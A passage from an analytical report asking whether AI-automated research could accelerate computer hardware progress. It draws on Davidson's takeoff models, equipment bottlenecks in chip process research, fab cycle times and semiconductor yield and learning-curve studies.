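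How much of this reaches the buyer depends on the price of an A14 wafer. In the *Defying Moore* figures, the step from 5 to 3 nanometres lowered the cost per transistor by only about 4%. If A14 brings a similarly small reduction, its wafers will cost about 15% more than N2 wafers.

| Rise in wafer price from N2 to A14 | Arithmetic per wafer dollar | Growth per year | r, if cumulative input grows 5.4% a year |
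|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32–1.38× | 9–11% | 1.7–2.0 |
| 15% | 1.15–1.20× | 5–6% | 0.9–1.1 |
| 30% | 1.02–1.06× | 0.5–2% | 0.1–0.4 |

The middle row suggests an r of about 1 for the process alone, around a fifth of the value Davidson uses for hardware as a whole. The calculation somewhat favors A14. It counts the extra circuitry and the extra speed in full, but a chip that used both would draw about 20% more power, and many large chips already run close to their power limit. It also assumes that A14's yield matches N2's from the start. On the other hand, it leaves out the money saved over a chip's life by running the same circuits at the same speed with 25 to 30% less power.

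One planned node is weak evidence for a long-run parameter, and research spending might grow faster than 5.4% during these years, which would make r lower. Even the top row, with no rise in wafer price, gives an r of at most 2. Forethought's adjustments would reduce that to 1.6, and the middle row to between 0.7 and 0.9. Better processes alone probably wouldn't sustain acceleration, but they would strengthen a feedback loop that also includes chip design and software, because the contributions of all three add together.

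### The case for fitting the whole trend

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* extrapolates the relationship between total hardware research and total hardware progress, rather than splitting that progress into its parts, and calls this an "outside view". He writes that studying current chip technology in detail might show that the forecast is too high, but that this isn't obvious. The equation already makes each doubling harder than the last, and the Full Takeoff Model also reduces r towards zero as FLOP/$ nears physical limits. A new way of computing could bring faster progress than the current one.

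A good argument for this is that each source of improvement eventually runs out, but someone who models each one separately will miss what replaces it. In discussing software, Davidson describes his model as adding up many one-time gains of this kind. Similarly, when the cost per transistor stopped falling quickly, hardware designers got more out of each transistor by specialising chips for AI. A forecast made in 2010 from transistor costs alone would have been too pessimistic about GPUs.

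The whole trend is probably the safer guide for forecasting total FLOP/$ over a decade or more, but it is much less useful for predicting what AI will do for factories. It doesn't separate progress in chip design from progress in manufacturing processes, and the two reach the market at very different speeds. A new design for an existing node doesn't have to wait the five to seven years that TSMC needs for a new node. A model that applies r = 5.2 to manufacturing research therefore counts design gains as manufacturing gains. If a model instead applies a new node's delay to all of r, it predicts design gains much later than they could arrive.

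### A sudden increase in research

Because r applies to cumulative input, more research this year changes the growth rate of FLOP/$ only gradually. Davidson forecasts that human research spending will grow 17% a year after "wake up", based partly on recent spending at NVIDIA and ASML and on past episodes such as 1950 to 1962, when American defence research grew 15% a year. He would be surprised by anything below 8% or above 35%. If spending kept growing at 17%, cumulative input would eventually grow at that rate too, and FLOP/$ would grow by 5.2 × 17%, or 88% a year, doubling about every nine months.

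If yearly research has been growing at 5% for decades, the accumulated total equals about 20 years of research at the current level. Even if yearly research starts growing faster, it takes years to make much difference to that total.

| Years after yearly research starts growing at 17% | Growth in cumulative input | Growth in FLOP/$ with r = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 26% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 29% |
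| 3 | 7.0% | 36% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 44% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 61% |

Davidson puts the lag at more than ten years, and worries that the Full Takeoff Model is too conservative because it leaves out a one-time jump in spending at "wake up". Until then, the rule predicts a slowdown, because yearly research spending had been growing at only about 4 to 5% and growth in the cumulative total was falling towards that rate. If the total grew at 4% a year, FLOP/$ would grow by 21% a year and take more than three years to double.

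AI labour could produce a much larger jump than any government budget. If AI multiplied all research input by ten overnight, the industry would add ten years' worth of research to the existing 20 in the first year, raising the cumulative total by half. With r at 5.2, FLOP/$ would rise about eightfold in that year. Nothing in the historical data resembles such a jump, and it is hard to believe for a manufacturing process, since a node's planned gain is below 40% before accounting for any rise in wafer prices.

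Part of the problem is that the calculation treats ten years of research squeezed into one year as equal to ten years of research. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and can't build on results that don't exist yet. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and usually represent it with an exponent, λ, so that each year's effective input is:

effective input = (actual input)^λ

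Ten times the researchers do ten times as much useful research in a year if λ is 1, but only about 3.2 times as much if λ is 0.5.

Adding this penalty also changes the estimate of r. If λ is 0.5, past research counted for less than the spending figures suggest, so r must be about twice as high, 10.4, to explain the same growth in FLOP/$. The two changes cancel exactly when research grows slowly and steadily, so the historical trend fits both versions equally well. But for a sudden jump in research, like the example above, a λ of 0.5 cuts the first-year gain from eightfold to about 2.2-fold. The default in *GATE*, 0.14, is an even stronger penalty. The response of chip progress to a burst of AI research therefore depends heavily on λ, which is hard to estimate from decades of smooth growth.

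Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit, although even a low λ implies that it can. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. The factory can use only a limited amount of research effort at any given time.

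Trammell represents the ceiling with a separate input he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever allows people or AI systems to divide up research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. The scarcer of research effort and this technology then limits effective research input. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard prediction still holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology the research is meant to improve, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

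He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually slowed technology more than this ceiling has. If so, estimates of r from past data come from a period when the ceiling rarely mattered, so they can't show where it is.

Trammell focuses mainly on AI research, where he expects automation to raise the ceiling considerably because AI systems can share code and results without years of training. He adds that AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent or choosing better experiments, neither of which requires more researchers. Both points apply to chip research too. A process engineer who picks the right change on the second attempt instead of the fifth saves three rounds of waiting, and an accurate simulator of a production line would let a team test many changes at once. But where no simulator is accurate enough, the team has to run real wafers, and a larger team of AI researchers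 would have to wait for the same results.

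## Physical experiments in process research

In a typical process experiment, engineers change a temperature, a gas flow or the order of two steps, then make test structures on a wafer and measure the result. More thinking doesn't make the machines faster, so a takeoff model needs a rule for how much progress a company gets from extra thinking when its experimental equipment stays the same. In the Full Takeoff Model, that rule depends mainly on the equipment share, α (alpha), and the substitution parameter, ρ (rho).

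### The equipment share

In its simplest form, Davidson's formula for hardware research is:

input = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

As before, K stands for research equipment, L for human researchers, C for the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f for the share of cognitive tasks that AI does.

The three exponents add up to 1, so doubling people, AI and equipment together doubles research input. Doubling only one of them raises it by less. If α is 0.3 and AI does half of the cognitive tasks, the exponent on C is 0.35, and doubling AI labour raises research input by 27%.

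According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's α of 0.3 comes from data on research and development in general, not on semiconductors. Labour receives about 65% of spending in those data, and perhaps as much as 90% if some subcategories count as labour, so any α from 0.10 to 0.35 would fit.

The model also has no separate category for physical labour. Davidson suggests grouping any research labour that isn't cognitive with the tasks that equipment does. A technician who repairs a vacuum pump or carries wafers to a microscope would then count towards α, even though company accounts record the technician's pay as salary. For a laboratory with many technicians, the right α is therefore higher than the share of spending on machines and materials.

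The equipment share affects whether hardware research can keep accelerating. Suppose AI does all the cognitive work, and spending on chips and the amount of equipment both stay constant. Each doubling of cumulative research input doubles FLOP/$ r times. That doubles the compute available for AI researchers r times, which doubles yearly research input (1 − α) × r times. If yearly input more than doubles while the cumulative total doubles, the next doubling of the total comes sooner. Progress therefore accelerates if:

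(1 − α) × r > 1

If α is 0.3 and r is about 5, the left side is about 3.5, well above the threshold. A larger equipment share requires a higher return on research to reach it.

| Equipment share (α) | Lowest r at which progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 |

For hardware as a whole, Davidson's r of 5.2 passes the test easily, even if the equipment share, α, is 0.6. For the manufacturing process alone, TSMC's planned gains for A14 suggested an r of about 1, and 2 at most. An r of 1 fails if research needs any equipment. An r of 2 passes if α is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.6.

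### When equipment becomes the bottleneck

The simple formula overstates research input when thinking becomes very abundant. With α at 0.3, it gives about 16,000 times as much research input for a million times as much thinking, with the same tools and the same supply of test wafers. A process team could not use that much thinking, because it would soon have analysed all its measurements and would need new ones.

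The full model replaces the formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard way for economists to represent inputs that can only partly replace each other. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* puts three such functions at the core of the model, one each for hardware research, software research, and goods and services. When AI does all the cognitive work, a simplified version for hardware research is:

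input = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K and C are multiples of their starting levels, so both begin at 1. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches the simple formula. The further ρ falls below 0, the less extra thinking can make up for scarce equipment. For any negative ρ, research input cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) if equipment stays at its starting level, however much thinking AI supplies.

If thinking increases 100-fold and equipment stays the same, with α at 0.3 and ρ at −0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.3 + 0.7 × 100^(−0.5), or 0.37. Raising that to the power of −2 gives 7.3 times the original research input. Other values give very different answers.

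| α | ρ | Research input with 100 times the thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Near 0 | 25× | None |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 7.3× | 11× |
| 0.3 | −2 | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 0.6 | Near 0 | 6.3× | None |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 2.4× | 2.8× |
| 0.6 | −2 | 1.3× | 1.3× |

A hundredfold increase is modest by the standards of these models. Davidson assumes that an AI system able to do all cognitive tasks would be about 60 times as productive in research as a human, before counting how many copies a company can run. He multiplies a factor of 10 for faster thinking, 3 for working without sleep or leisure, and 2 for better motivation. All three increase the amount of thinking done, without making equipment such as etching machines run faster.

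The penalty for researchers duplicating each other's work, λ, lowers the results further. Davidson applies it before combining thinking with equipment. His rough best guess for λ is two thirds, so a 100-fold increase in thinking counts as only about a 22-fold increase. With α at 0.3 and ρ at −0.5, research input then rises 4.9-fold instead of 7.3-fold.

Davidson chose values of ρ that make research much less dependent on physical equipment than the wider economy is. He based this on a thought experiment in which billions of copies of the smartest minds run on computers at 100 times human speed. It seemed to him that they could speed up research a great deal, but that with existing technology they could not increase the supply of goods and services by nearly as much. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that unlimited cognitive labour would raise the economy's output only about fourfold if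 technology and physical capital stayed the same. In the simplified function, a fourfold ceiling with an equipment share of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −0.5.

The thought experiment is convincing for research in general, which includes mathematics and software, but weaker for process research. If a billion brilliant process engineers shared one pilot line, they could plan excellent experiments, but most of them would have to wait for the next wafer. They might find better uses for old data or build better simulators, so the maximum pace of research could still be well above today's. But there is little reason to give process research the same ρ as software research.

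A negative ρ also makes the condition for acceleration harder to meet over time. In that condition, 1 − α is the percentage by which research input rises when thinking increases by 1%. This percentage is constant in the simple formula, but in the CES function with a negative ρ, it falls as thinking becomes more abundant.

| Thinking, relative to the start | Gain in input from 1% more thinking (α = 0.3, ρ = −0.5) | That gain × r, with r = 5.2 |
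|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.70% | 3.6 |
| 10× | 0.42% | 2.2 |
| 100× | 0.19% | 1.0 |
| 1,000× | 0.07% | 0.4 |

With these values, the loop accelerates strongly at first, then stops accelerating once cognitive labour per unit of equipment has grown about 100-fold. With ρ at −2, it stops accelerating after about threefold growth. After thousand-fold growth, even in the milder case, doubling cognitive labour again would add only about 4% to research input. Forethought leaves out this decline because it fixes the figure for cognitive labour at 60%.

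More equipment would raise the ceiling, and the Full Takeoff Model includes such growth. It invests part of the economy's output in capital and divides the capital stock between research and ordinary production, so research gets more equipment as AI makes the economy richer. Davidson notes that this growth eventually levels off, because more thinking adds little to output once it is abundant, and that it takes unrealistically long to pick up again. The model also assumes that money can freely buy research equipment, even if the laboratory needs a lithography scanner that the toolmaker has already promised to someone else.

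### Whether money can buy more experiments

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the same problem for a laboratory with a fixed budget. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, and the laboratory can move money between people and machines as their costs change. The parameter θ has the same role as ρ.

Cheaper thinking increases research input much more if a laboratory can shift money to equipment. Suppose thinking becomes 100 times cheaper, equipment initially takes 30% of the budget, and θ is −1. A laboratory that can't get more equipment increases its research input at most about 3.3-fold. One that can buy equipment at the old price would shift most of its budget to it and have 2.7 times as much equipment and 7.3 times the research input. If equipment initially takes 60% of the budget, research input rises 1.7-fold without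 more equipment and 2.4-fold with it.

So a ρ of −1 with a flexible budget gives the same result as a ρ of −0.5 with fixed equipment. Two people could agree on how much research depends on experiments and still choose different values of ρ, because one of them expects the laboratory to expand its pilot line. Fixed equipment is the better assumption for process research over a few months. Over several years it becomes too pessimistic, by an amount that depends on how quickly toolmakers can deliver.

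Jones cites some evidence that θ is around −1. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found negative values throughout, with a median of about −1. But they measured how results changed with the people on a research project, not with the machines, so their estimates are evidence about how well a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. Applying the same number to the balance between engineers and test wafers is a guess, although a reasonable starting point.

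Jones also suggests two informal tests. The first is whether failure at one task ruins the whole result, in which case θ must be zero or lower. Chipmaking fits this well, since one bad step can ruin a wafer after hundreds of good ones. The second is whether progress took off when some important research task became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for a large statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer about a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, so something else must have been holding it back.

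Semiconductor engineers have also used ever faster computers for decades, yet Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over the same period. Faster computers clearly didn't remove the other limits on progress. But this is limited evidence about how much AI would help, because the problems were also getting harder and a faster computer does only a narrow part of an engineer's thinking. AI that could also form hypotheses and plan experiments would ease more of the bottleneck than faster computers did.

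In Jones's model, if θ is −1 and AI becomes unlimited in everything it does, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/s², where s is the share of the original budget spent on things AI doesn't improve.

| Share of budget that AI doesn't improve | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100× |
| 30% | 11× |
| 33% | 9× |
| 50% | 4× |
| 60% | 2.8× |

Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as the threshold for transformative AI. Under this formula, a tenfold speed-up is impossible if the unimproved share is above about 32%, so Davidson's α of 0.3 would only just allow it. The unimproved share also includes any human tasks that AI can't take over, and a small amount of such work would push it above 32%.

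These are the immediate effects at a given state of the technology. Jones expects the longer-run gain in fields like chipmaking to be smaller, because each advance makes the next one harder. Jones also expects AI's effect to differ greatly between fields. Extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly. Chip design resembles software, except that the finished chip must be made and tested, while process development is much closer to the experimental sciences.

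### What share fits process research

Jones reports that labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD data. The remaining third is close to Davidson's 0.3, but much of it pays for buildings and materials, and the figure is an average across industries with very different needs.

Using one average equipment share for all hardware research can be misleading even if the average is right. Suppose half of hardware research is design work with an equipment share of 0.1, and the other half is process work with a share of 0.5, so the average is 0.3. With ρ at −0.5, a hundred times as much thinking would raise research input 28-fold in design and 3.3-fold in process work. A model that used the average would give a 7.3-fold gain for both, which underestimates AI's effect on chip design and overestimates its effect on process work.

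One can estimate α for a process team by comparing the cost of its thinking with the cost of its experiments. In an invented example, a team has 100 engineers who each cost $250,000 a year, and it runs 250 test wafers a month at $10,000 each, including tool time and measurement. The team spends $25 million a year on thinking and $30 million on experiments, so α is 30/55, or 0.55. With half as many wafers, it would be 0.38. So α can easily exceed 0.3 when engineers each run a few expensive wafers a month.

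Company accounts may not record all of this cost as research. Fab engineers also learn from wafers that the company goes on to sell, and the machines involved may be counted as manufacturing investment. This could matter at TSMC, where Davidson found that research spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year, while he expected capital spending to grow by 35% a year from 2018 to 2022. Most of that investment was surely for production, but if even a small part also served as experimental equipment, the research budget alone would understate α.

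Spending is also an imperfect guide because the equipment share includes the cost of an experiment but not the time it takes. A cheap experiment can still hold up a project for weeks, since a wafer may spend a long time in the fab before anyone can measure the result.

The general figure of 0.3 is therefore probably too low for process development. The 0.6 in the examples above illustrates an equipment-heavy field, and the true value could be higher or lower. For a forecast of total FLOP/$, 0.3 is easier to defend because part of the research is design work.

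### Humans and algorithms tuning an etch process

The formula treats thinking and experiments as separate inputs, but better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments an engineer needs. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023), a *Nature* study from the toolmaker Lam Research, measured this under controlled conditions.

The experiment was a game built around a simulated plasma etch, in which a machine cuts a deep, narrow hole into a film of silicon dioxide. A player chose a recipe, meaning a set of values for the machine's controls, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and the simulator returned the shape of the resulting hole. Players tried to meet every target for that shape at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the tool,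 so a batch of four cost $5,000. The score did not include salaries or computing costs.

The human players included senior and junior process engineers as well as people with no experience of the work. The best of them, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent roughly half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

The computer players used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the next recipe, and updates the model with the new result. The algorithms started with no information about etching, and fewer than 5% of their attempts cost less than the best engineer's. There were so many possible combinations of settings that they spent most of their money testing unpromising ones.

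When the engineer did the rough tuning and then gave the algorithms the data and a narrower range of settings, the best algorithm typically reached the target for $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone. The handover worked best once the engineer had collected enough data to guide the algorithms, but before paying for much of the fine tuning, which algorithms did more cheaply.

This is good evidence that choosing experiments better can save wafers. Experience roughly halved the cost of the experiments needed, and adding an algorithm at the right moment halved it again. The score counted only experiments, so the savings came from running fewer of them rather than from thinking faster between them.

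But the game was much simpler than developing a real process. It covered a single etch step, whereas on a production line a change that improves the hole may spoil a later layer. The wafers were simulated, and a simulator can include only the effects its builders knew how to describe. The main reported saving is relative to one engineer's performance, so a different expert might have gained more or less from the same help.

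The algorithms' weak start is probably the result that applies least today. They had no information about plasma chemistry, while a current language model has at least been trained on text about it and could suggest a sensible region to search. It might therefore take over some of the rough tuning that needed an engineer in 2023. The game did not test this, and textbook knowledge may be a poor substitute for years of working with a particular machine.

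### Fewer wafers for each answer

If AI only speeds up the thinking between experiments, it raises C in the formula but leaves K unchanged, so the ceilings above apply. But halving the number of wafers needed for each answer has the same effect as doubling K. The table adds such a saving to the earlier example of 100 times as much thinking.

| α | ρ | 100 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking and half the wafers per answer |
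|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Near 0 | 25× | 31× |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 7.3× | 13× |
| 0.3 | −2 | 1.8× | 3.7× |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 2.4× | 4.6× |

The saving adds about a quarter to research input where equipment barely limits research, and almost doubles it where equipment is a tight bottleneck. With a tight bottleneck, the saving matters more than the hundredfold increase in thinking. So in a fab short of tool time, an AI system that picks good experiments could be more useful than one that produces many ideas quickly.

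Simulation could go further by replacing some experiments. In the formula, that moves tasks from equipment to computing and so lowers α. If a simulator took over half the experiments in a field with an equipment share of 0.6, the share would fall to 0.3. With ρ at −0.5, the gain from 100 times the thinking would rise from 2.4-fold to at least 7.3-fold, and to about 13-fold if the team used the freed equipment for the remaining experiments. But engineers have to check a simulator against measurements from real wafers, and they have the fewest of these for new materials and transistor structures.

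Davidson suggests raising ρ if AI makes new ways of working possible, and lowering it if progress creates important new tasks that AI can't do. By that reasoning, better experimental planning is a reason to raise ρ, while a new node that needs types of measurement nobody has yet automated is a reason to lower it. Lam's game doesn't show which effect is larger, because it did not vary the amount of thinking while holding the number of wafers fixed.

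Halving the number of wafers engineers need would raise research input only once, and the ceiling would then apply again at the higher level. For the feedback loop to keep accelerating progress with the same equipment, AI would have to keep reducing the number of wafers as it improved. Suppose equipment is such a tight bottleneck that research input rises only when engineers need fewer wafers, and that each hundredfold increase in thinking halves the number they need. Input then rises by about 0.15% for every 1% of extra thinking, and progress accelerates only if r is above 6.6, which is higher than Davidson's estimate for hardware as a whole. If each hundredfold increase instead cut the number of wafers tenfold, progress would accelerate with an r above 2.

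## How fabs learn and how far AI can shorten it

The takeoff models that simulate hardware have no variable for finding and removing defects. How much AI could speed up that work depends on how long each test wafer takes and how many rounds of testing engineers need. Raising the yield has a much smaller maximum gain than the models' other sources of progress.

### One learning cycle

A learning cycle is one round of changing a process and finding out what the change did. If too many chips fail because some connections between layers are open, it might go like this:

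1. Engineers suspect that an etch step leaves residue at the bottom of some holes, so they make the etch slightly longer.
2. They send a lot, usually 25 wafers, through the fab, with the new setting on half of the wafers and the old one on the rest.
3. Inspection tools look for particles and misshapen features after selected steps.
4. Once the wafers are finished, electrical testers measure the transistors and wiring and find out which chips work.
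5. Engineers compare the failures with the inspection results and the tools' records, and may cut open a failed chip to examine it under a microscope.
6. They keep or reject the longer etch and choose the next change.

Failures can come from dirt, but also from a step drifting outside its tolerance, for example by leaving a film too thick. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) call these parametric errors and consider them the more serious problem in new processes, where engineers understand the settings less well. AI could help a good deal in diagnosing these errors and choosing what to change next.

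### Why a wafer takes months

An advanced logic process had 600 to 1,000 steps or more in 2017, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. In 2021 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, put the maximum at 1,400. Many of these steps repeat for each patterned layer, so fabs measure their speed in days per mask layer. Semiconductor Engineering gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days, with 0.8 at the best fabs. After comparing several other sources, EmbeddedRelated estimates 1 to 2 days, probably closer to 2.

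| Process | Mask layers | Days in the fab |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | About 40 |
| 14/10 nm | 60 | About 60 |
| 7 nm, projected in 2017 | 80–85 | 80–85 |
| 5 nm, projected in 2017 | About 100 | About 100 |
| 2 nm, typical in 2025 | Not given | About 120 |

The two projections assumed that fabs would keep their older lithography scanners. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners can print some patterns in one exposure instead of several, and an ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that they could save at least a month at 7 nanometres. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* also credits extra EUV layers with shortening the cycle time of its 6-nanometre process, a reduction that came from a new machine rather than better analysis.

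The 2-nanometre figure comes from Rapidus, a Japanese foundry that plans to start mass production in 2027. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises a cycle time of 50 days instead of the typical 120, and 15 days for urgent lots. The 120-day figure is a reasonable estimate, since the Semiconductor Industry Association's range for advanced processes was 14 to 20 weeks, or 98 to 140 days. However, Rapidus sells speed and so has a reason to make its rivals look slow, and Ishimaru, of Rapidus, has even spoken of nearly six months.

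Wafers spend most of this time waiting. A scanner may need only a minute for each wafer, but 45 minutes can pass before the whole lot is ready to move on, and then the lot joins the queue for the next machine. The average time in the fab follows a simple rule:

time in the fab = lots in the fab ÷ lots started per month

With 12,000 lots in the fab and 4,000 started each month, a lot takes three months. Starting fewer lots would shorten the queues, but the fab would then produce fewer chips. To shorten them without losing output, the fab needs faster machines, fewer breakdowns or better scheduling. AI could help with scheduling and maintenance, but queues grow quickly when a fab runs close to full capacity, as leading fabs do while demand for AI chips exceeds supply. Managers can also move experimental wafers ahead in the queue, which delays customers' wafers.

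### What a higher yield is worth

The simplest formula for yield is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Area is the size of the chip in square centimetres, and defect density is the number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. If defects land at random, the average number on a chip is area × defect density, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips without any. Designers also add spare circuits or sell chips with the faulty parts switched off. Large chips therefore often have higher yields than the formula predicts, but the formula describes the general pattern well.

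An 8 cm² chip is close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure. At 0.1 defects per cm², its yield is 45%. Halving the defect density raises the yield to 67%, so the same number of wafers produces about 50% more good chips.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Gain over the row above | Yield of a 1 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | | 82% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 123% | 90% |
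| 0.05 | 67% | 49% | 95% |
| 0.025 | 82% | 22% | 98% |
| 0.0125 | 90% | 11% | 99% |
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

The 49% gain comes only once. The next halving adds 22%, and even a perfect process would produce only 2.2 times as many good chips as one with a 45% yield, a little more than one doubling. Takeoff models treat hardware progress as a long series of doublings. In *GATE*, for example, the default ceiling on hardware efficiency is a 100,000-fold improvement, or almost 17 doublings. Higher yield could supply only a small part of that, and hardly any for small chips.

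Poor yields can still be expensive while they last. Appleyard and colleagues divide the cost of a wafer by the number of good chips on it, so a 20% loss in yield raises the cost of each good chip by 25%. They applied this calculation to eight processes for making 4-megabit memory chips, assuming that every wafer cost $1,000. On that assumption, a chip would have cost about $15 with no yield losses, and one early producer with poor yields would have paid almost $14 more per chip than the producer with the best yields.

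Yield has a different role from shrinking transistors. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the cost of a transistor as:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of good silicon) × silicon area per transistor

Yield affects only the first factor. In Flamm's stylised history, each new node halved the second factor while processing cost per area stayed roughly constant. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by 21% a year when a new node came every three years, and by almost 30% a year when one came every two. Engineers could repeat this for decades because each node started from the smaller transistors of the last one. Yield usually drops again when a new node arrives, so a company that learns faster reaches roughly the same high yield sooner.

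### What the learning studies found

Economists usually measure learning as the fall in unit cost each time a company doubles its total output to date. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated this fall for seven generations of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, using quarterly data on 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20% per doubling, with estimates for individual types of chip between 10% and 27%.

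This rate can produce a large total reduction, because cumulative output doubles quickly when a product is new. According to Irwin and Klenow, as much as 90% of a new chip's early output can fail, and the failure rate can later drop below 10%. Raising yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost per good chip to a ninth. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, that takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. A mature product takes much longer to double its cumulative output, and by then its yield has little room to improve. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, also found stronger learning effects early in a product's life.

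Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a similar rate of about 22%, using a model of the industry and more recent, confidential data for 2004 to 2019. They find that foundries learn from making a particular product, from their other technologies and from foundries in other countries. Their estimate is much smaller when they leave out learning across borders.

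These figures rely on estimated costs. Irwin and Klenow had no data on companies' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. Goldberg and colleagues also calculate costs from a model. Prices can fall because competitors enter the market or because a new machine works faster, even if nobody has learned from earlier wafers. The agreement between 20% and 22% is encouraging, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement.

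The studies disagree about whether learning carries over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found weak evidence of it in only two of seven DRAM generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found it was pervasive in EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its data without power. Goldberg and colleagues found learning across technologies within a foundry. This matters for a feedback loop because, if knowledge carries over, AI that improves one process also gives engineers a better start on the next. Otherwise, they have to achieve most of the gain again at each node.

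TSMC's defect trends suggest that at least some knowledge carries over from one node to the next. Its N5 process had fewer defects than the previous node, the 7-nanometre N7, at the same stage of production. N7 had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began, according to AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*. At that density, the simple formula gives a yield of 49% for an 8 cm² chip.

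A chart that TSMC presented in April 2025 adds N3 and N2. It runs from three quarters before volume production to six quarters after, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Defects fell fastest on N5 and more gradually on N7. TSMC said that two quarters before volume production, N2 had a lower defect density than the three older nodes had at the same stage, even though it introduced a new type of transistor. The article describes N2's curve less favourably, saying that N2 started with more defects than N5, then improved quickly and closely followed N3.

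TSMC chose these comparisons for an audience of customers, so they are not neutral evidence. They also can't show whether engineers have become better at learning, because N2 was a harder process than N7. TSMC presumably had better analysis software for N2, and if that roughly offset the added difficulty, the curves would look similar even though the software had helped a lot.

### Wafers, time or engineering effort

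As a company ramps up a process, the number of wafers it has run, the time elapsed and the engineering work done all increase together, so a correlation between cumulative output and cost can't show which of them produced the learning. AI adds only to the engineering work. If learning depends mostly on wafers or time, a large supply of AI engineers would change little.

The evidence is mixed on whether fabs learn from production volume itself. TSMC names volume and the variety of products on a process as the main drivers of faster defect reduction. More wafers make rare faults easier to find, and different chip designs expose different weaknesses. But Irwin and Klenow cite an earlier study by Gruber that found no significant learning from cumulative DRAM output after accounting for time and current output. Their own simple estimates still showed learning from cumulative output when they added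 time, so Gruber's result doesn't settle the question.

The best evidence that engineering effort speeds up learning comes from Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They conclude that fabs learn through deliberate work to improve yields, rather than as a by-product of making more chips. An earlier version of their analysis, which Appleyard and colleagues summarise, found that fabs could learn faster by assigning more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving, especially to reduce parametric errors. If AI labour has a similar effect, it could speed up learning even at the same production volume.

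Engineers were also scarce in these fabs. Hatch and Mowery found that a new process disrupted learning on existing ones, because managers moved engineers away to debug it. AI that took over part of the debugging could therefore help the older production lines too. Fabs also did better if they developed the process in a dedicated facility near the factory, with the same equipment in both places. Some knowledge was specific to the place where engineers developed the process, and the company lost it in the transfer. More analysis could help explain why the same recipe gives different results on two machines, but it wouldn't make the machines identical.

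These results date from the 1990s, and the changes in human staffing behind them were tiny compared with what takeoff models assume. If a fab did a thousand times as much analysis, it would run short of data.

Even a simple comparison can take many wafers. Suppose a change raises a chip's yield from 67% to 69%. Engineers would need about 4,400 chips with the change and 4,400 without it for the expected difference to be twice the random error. At 60 chips per wafer, this takes almost 150 wafers, or about six lots. The real number would probably be higher, since chips on the same wafer tend to share problems. AI could do better by using inspection data, which contain more information than pass-or-fail results, but it could not tell a small improvement from chance if the wafers contained too little evidence.

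The studies fit best with the view that the number of wafers limits how much engineers can learn, and engineering effort determines how much of that they actually learn. If so, AI should help most in fabs that collect more data than their engineers can use, and least early in development, when there are few wafers.

### When processing takes most of the time

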